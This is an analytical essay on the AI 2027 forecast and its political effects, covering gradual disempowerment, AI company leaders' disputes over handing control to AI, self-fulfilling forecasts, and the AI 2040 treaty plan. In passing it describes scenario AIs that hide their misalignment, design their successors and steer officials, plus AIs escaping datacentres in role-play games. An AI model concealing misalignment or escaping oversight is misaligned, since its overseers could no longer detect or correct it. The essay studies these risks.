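Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a different danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. Jedlička summarises the outcome as an effective state bureaucracy run by AI, with no working mechanism for democratic participation.

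Citizens could be left with very little influence without anyone staging a coup. A ministry that replaces its analysts with a better AI may be making a good decision, and so may the thousands of other organisations that do the same, even if together they produce this result. There is also no meeting like the Committee's at which two changed votes could prevent it.

This starts to happen in the slowdown ending. By 2029, almost all government revenue is about to come from taxing AI companies, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the country to a poor state with giant oil fields. Rulers who live on oil money can ignore their taxpayers. People have generous incomes and a superintelligent adviser on their phones, but the government no longer depends on their work. Aligning the AI doesn't solve this problem, because an aligned AI may be working for institutions that no longer serve the public.

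After December 2027, the race ending is a very fast version of the same process. Officials keep their titles and their formal right to say no, but almost always approve what Agent-5 recommends. The main difference is that Agent-5 pursues this outcome deliberately, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* it can happen without any human or AI intending it.

### The companies argue about control

In autumn 2026, the leaders of the real AI companies began to argue publicly about handing decisions to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”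 That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball says he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company said much the same. Permanent rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier and was reporting conversations, not survey results.

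The dispute became much more heated on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

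Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

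Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements and considered Axios's framing uncharitable at best. All the companies involved are competing for customers and political support, so none of their leaders is neutral about the others.

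Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it wouldn't prevent AI 2027's race ending. In that ending, Agent-5 completes tasks and gives advice without being appointed to govern, and officials gradually stop making the decisions they sign.

His warning against letting AI develop its successors without meaningful human supervision is more convincing. The Committee allows this when it lets Agent-4 design Agent-5. It is also hard to avoid in practice. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that Claude had written over 90% of its codebase by September and is speeding up the development of the next model. Requiring people to supervise this work won't achieve much if they can't keep up with it.

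In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) quotes two principles that OpenAI has since proposed. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a company should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. The second principle could still constrain a company if someone outside it judged the safeguards. In AI 2027, though, OpenBrain's own leaders decide that a few quick fixes have made Agent-4 safe.

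Mowshowitz thinks most company leaders sincerely dislike the idea of a handover but have no workable alternative. The only way he knows to avoid both a handover and something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. He also relays a more limited proposal from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. It proposes that companies report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated, so that officials could see humans losing control before a committee had to vote on it.

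## Did the scenario change the politics it describes?

Reports from the companies could show officials a loss of control as it happened, but AI 2027 described one to them two and a half years before it happens in the story. Vice President JD Vance has read the scenario. This makes its predictions harder to judge, because the people it describes can change their behaviour after reading it.

The AI Futures Project says its goal is predictive accuracy. In a footnote to AI 2027, the team says that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The team denies doing this and writes, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". There is no good reason to doubt that, but a forecast can affect events regardless of what the forecaster hopes.

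### How a forecast can fulfil or defeat itself

The sociologist Robert Merton explained self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948 with a story about a bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but it has lent out most of its depositors' money and can't get it back quickly. When a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, the bank runs out of cash, and the rumour comes true. Even a depositor who knows the rumour is false should join the queue if enough others believe it. In the same way, a government that doubts superintelligence is near might still race towards it if it thought its rival was racing.

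Merton had described the opposite effect in 1936. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism, and Merton suggested that this prediction helped spread the labour movement, which then kept the prediction from coming true. Both kinds of forecast are performative, meaning that people change the behaviour a forecast describes because they have read and believed it.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for this, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954, by publishing a number that is still right after people have reacted to it. Suppose that the chance of a race between the US and China is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point. If the forecast is *q*, the chance becomes:

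0.3 + 0.5 × *q*

If the chance of a race is 30% without a forecast, and publishing a forecast adds half the published figure to that chance, then a forecaster who publishes 30% raises the chance to 45% and is wrong. Only a forecast of 60% is right, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Publishing that forecast doubles the risk, so a forecaster who aims for accuracy can still help cause a race.

If the forecast frightens governments into cooperating, it instead makes the outcome it predicts less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance is 80% without a forecast and falls by 0.6 points for each percentage point in the published forecast. The accurate forecast is then 50%, because publishing it lowers the chance to 50%. Nobody knows the size of AI 2027's effect or even its direction, so the best evidence is who read the scenario and what they did next.

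### Who read it?

AI 2027 quickly reached a large audience. The *New York Times* covered it on the day it came out. Six weeks later the newspaper published Ross Douthat's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In July 2025 a YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people worried about risks like AI, released a dramatised version that has had millions of views. The host of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, says millions of people also read the scenario itself.

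Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Kokotajlo testified to Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was going on.

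He asked for much more transparency. He said METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue AIs at OpenAI, and had six days on site. He also asked for Anthropic and OpenAI to use less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10% instead of around half. If labour and compute matter equally, as in Ajeya Cotra's simple model, a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress to about 45% (√0.2) of its previous pace. The companies would also have less compute for training new models.

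### Did it change a decision?

There is good evidence that officials read AI 2027 or listened to its lead author, but no public evidence that the scenario changed a decision. Hawley's subcommittee may have invited Kokotajlo because the scenario was famous, but he had also worked at OpenAI, and the attack on Hugging Face gave senators a more urgent reason to hold a hearing. Kokotajlo used that attack as his main example and didn't mention AI 2027 in his opening statement.

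Two months after Vance's interview, the White House published its main AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by declaring that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. That opening gives no sign that Vance's reading made the administration more cautious about racing.

AI 2027 probably didn't cause this language either. President Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, ten weeks before the scenario came out. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* credits the plan to three officials, none of them Vance. Companies had also for years been telling Washington about a race. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the US on AI. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

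By September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). This is closer to what Kokotajlo would have wanted. But by then officials had seen Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's viral warning, any of which could explain the change. An internal memo or an official's account of the meeting might show whether AI 2027 played a part.

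### Did readers learn to fear China or AI?

The blogger SE Gyges, who accused AI 2027 of reading like a pitch for OpenAI, thinks most readers took it as a warning about competition with China, and cites Vance's answer as proof. If the team hoped to make the White House take a pause seriously, it failed, because Vance treated a pause as something that might help China win. A guest on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Nathan Goes to China #3*, says that AI 2027 and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help to make it real by describing it.

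Another reader thought Gyges was being uncharitable. American policymakers had worried about competing with China for more than a decade, the reader argued, so it was a considerable success that the Vice President didn't immediately dismiss a pause. Gyges replied that politicians who have to choose between pausing and beating China will reject the pause "100 times out of 100".

Vance's answer fits both views, since nobody knows what he would have said without reading AI 2027. The scenario gives Gyges some support. The race ending implies that racing against China kills everyone. But in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets most of its American competitors' chips, and the US regains its lead over China and later helps bring down the Chinese government. A politician could reasonably conclude from the two endings that America should slow down only if it can still win. Neither ending shows the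 two countries agreeing to pause before they build superintelligence, the option Vance was asking about.

### Does it make the outcome seem inevitable?

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that stories about AI can narrow the range of policies governments consider. It compares three texts: one by MIRI, which fears extinction; Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress; and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalised people. All three present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writer's solution. MIRI's solution is a global "off switch", Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is a radical shift of power to the communities AI affects.

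The study uses only one text from each camp and doesn't discuss AI 2027. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. But some of their criticism applies to AI 2027, where the fate of humanity depends on one vote by ten people, and Congress, the courts, the states and America's allies can do almost nothing. A legislator who believed this might not bother to write a bill. There is little sign of that so far, since members of Congress introduced several bills on frontier AI in 2026.

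Some readers missed the uncertainty in the scenario's dates, partly because of its title. In the comments on a later post by the AI Futures Project, one reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year or two left. Kokotajlo objected that the team had always given a range of dates and that his own median had been 2028. The reader replied that 2027 had become the team's "claim to fame", whether they liked it or not.

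Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to monitor AI continuously and respond to what they observe. This works well for visible harms but badly if an AI knows it is misaligned and hides this until it no longer needs to, which is what Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours he fears. In AI 2027, Agent-4 would give such a government nothing to respond to before the leak.

### When a warning proves false

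AI 2027 describes a future that its authors hope to prevent. If governments read it, slowed AI development and survived, the forecast would have failed and the team would be delighted. It could then be hard to tell whether the scenario had been a useful warning or a false alarm. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that computers would misread the new date, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated, partly because countries that had done much less also had few problems.

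AI 2027 should count as a successful warning only if people did something differently and can point to the scenario as a reason, not just because a disaster didn't happen. If its readers raced to build AI because of it, it should also get blame for that. So far there isn't enough evidence for either conclusion, so the events of 2025 and 2026 can still serve as a fairly normal test of its forecasts.

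### Do governments follow their incentives?

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post on its blog, the team also challenges anyone proposing a policy to test it by writing a detailed and plausible story in which the policy succeeds. One check is whether the story's world is "in equilibrium", with the major actors behaving according to their incentives.

A reader objected that this treats governments as too rational, because Trump's tariffs and changing rules on chip exports seemed to follow his ego or whims more than any national interest. If Xi insulted him on television, American policy might change a great deal even though neither country's incentives had changed. The AI Futures Project replied that it didn't think the world was in equilibrium. It only wanted to mark a plan down for needing a major actor to behave very differently from its incentives. Someone could still defend such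 a plan by arguing that the President will probably be irrational in the way the plan needs.

This answer works well for plans, which shouldn't rely on a lucky whim, but less well for predictions. In 2026 Trump withdrew his executive order on AI testing at the last minute and signed it the following week, though his incentives can hardly have changed much in between. A forecaster who considered only incentives might have predicted the order but not the delay, and in the scenario's October 2027 a week's delay would span about a year of algorithmic research.

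### What *AI 2040* asks of governments

The AI Futures Project tested its own policy this way in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The introduction calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although the team does mean to predict what would happen if governments adopted it.

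America and China would declare their AI chips and let each other inspect them. Companies would publish how they train their most advanced models, which would let dozens of them catch up with the leaders. To discourage cheating, each country would put its new datacentres where the other could easily destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. In the mid-2030s they would pause development when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment.

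Scott Alexander explains the political premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. The plan still needs a lot from everyone:

| Who | What they have to do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The President | Stop racing and let China inspect American datacentres | In the team's sketches of other plans, talks fail because the US refuses inspections |
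| AI companies | Publish their research and accept limits on capabilities | The team expects the leading companies to oppose this strongly |
| Congress, courts and states | Provide money and legal authority, and let the deal stand | Any of them could obstruct it |
| China | Open its datacentres to foreign inspectors | It may prefer weaker AI that it fully controls |
| Other countries | Restrict chip sales and host datacentres that may become targets | They have their own interests and can demand a high price |
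| Later governments | Keep the deal until 2040 | American voters choose a President in 2032 and 2036 |

Friedman makes the most thorough political criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The team thinks China would agree because it is losing the race and would welcome a tie. Friedman answers that Washington is most likely to reject the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Inspectors can detect cheating, but they can't give a country a reason to stay in a deal it no longer likes. He also thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly commanding its industry as China does and China becoming as open to auditors as America.

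He recommends starting with smaller steps such as hotlines, shared tests and limited inspections. The real talks have gone this way so far, with a channel for reporting incidents and a pledge on military AI. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* takes superintelligence seriously but dismisses a deal to delay it until 2040 as absurd, and doubts the rest of the scenario as a result.

A reader who commented when Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040* asked why the government doesn't take over the companies. The reader argued that a President who believes superintelligence is close and dangerous enough to justify a deal with China is unlikely to leave it in private hands, and that a President who doesn't believe this has no reason to make the deal. The second claim is too strong, because a President might want a deal for fear of hacking or bioweapons. But the first is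 a real problem for *AI 2040*'s plan, and AI 2027's President does take much more control of the industry once he is frightened.

### Does *AI 2040* contradict AI 2027?

The two scenarios can both be right, because the team doesn't expect governments to follow its advice. 80,000 Hours gives the odds of Plan A or something like it as 5–20%, while Friedman reports 3–15% for Plan A. The difference may come from the wording or from a change of mind, since Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* mentions that Kokotajlo had already altered his estimate. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. Combined with the 80,000 Hours range, that implies a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Friedman adds that the team's own analysis gives the deal a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years,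 or about 6% a year.

Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* shows "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists". *AI 2040* shows a competent government that also has more time. AI is the main issue in its 2028 election and has not yet automated AI research, so voters can choose a President who will slow AI development. In *AI 2027*, the decisive vote comes a year before the election. *AI 2040* therefore says little about whether the President in *AI 2027* would have accepted a treaty.

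The team's role-playing games suggest a less deliberate way of reaching a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that players acting as presidents often let the race go too far and then reverse course after a shock, such as an AI escaping from its datacentre. The reversal usually came too late. In about four of the last hundred or so games, the world had shut down most AI datacentres by the end, while a rogue AI was still hiding on the internet and at least one government was running a small secret project. As in AI 2027, the public in the games was very angry but seldom achieved much.

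*AI 2040* abandons one of AI 2027's assumptions. In the introduction, the team says it doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the risk. AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a comfortable lead, and its slowdown ending depends on the company stopping first. If the team is now right, that ending is even less likely than it seemed in 2025, and the case for an agreement that binds every company is stronger.

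Kokotajlo also now wishes that *AI 2040* had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if the US had already accepted some of the burden. Regulating first would also save time, since the deal in *AI 2040* comes in 2029, after his median date for the automation of AI research. Both requests he made to the Senate in September fit this approach, because Congress could grant them without China's agreement.
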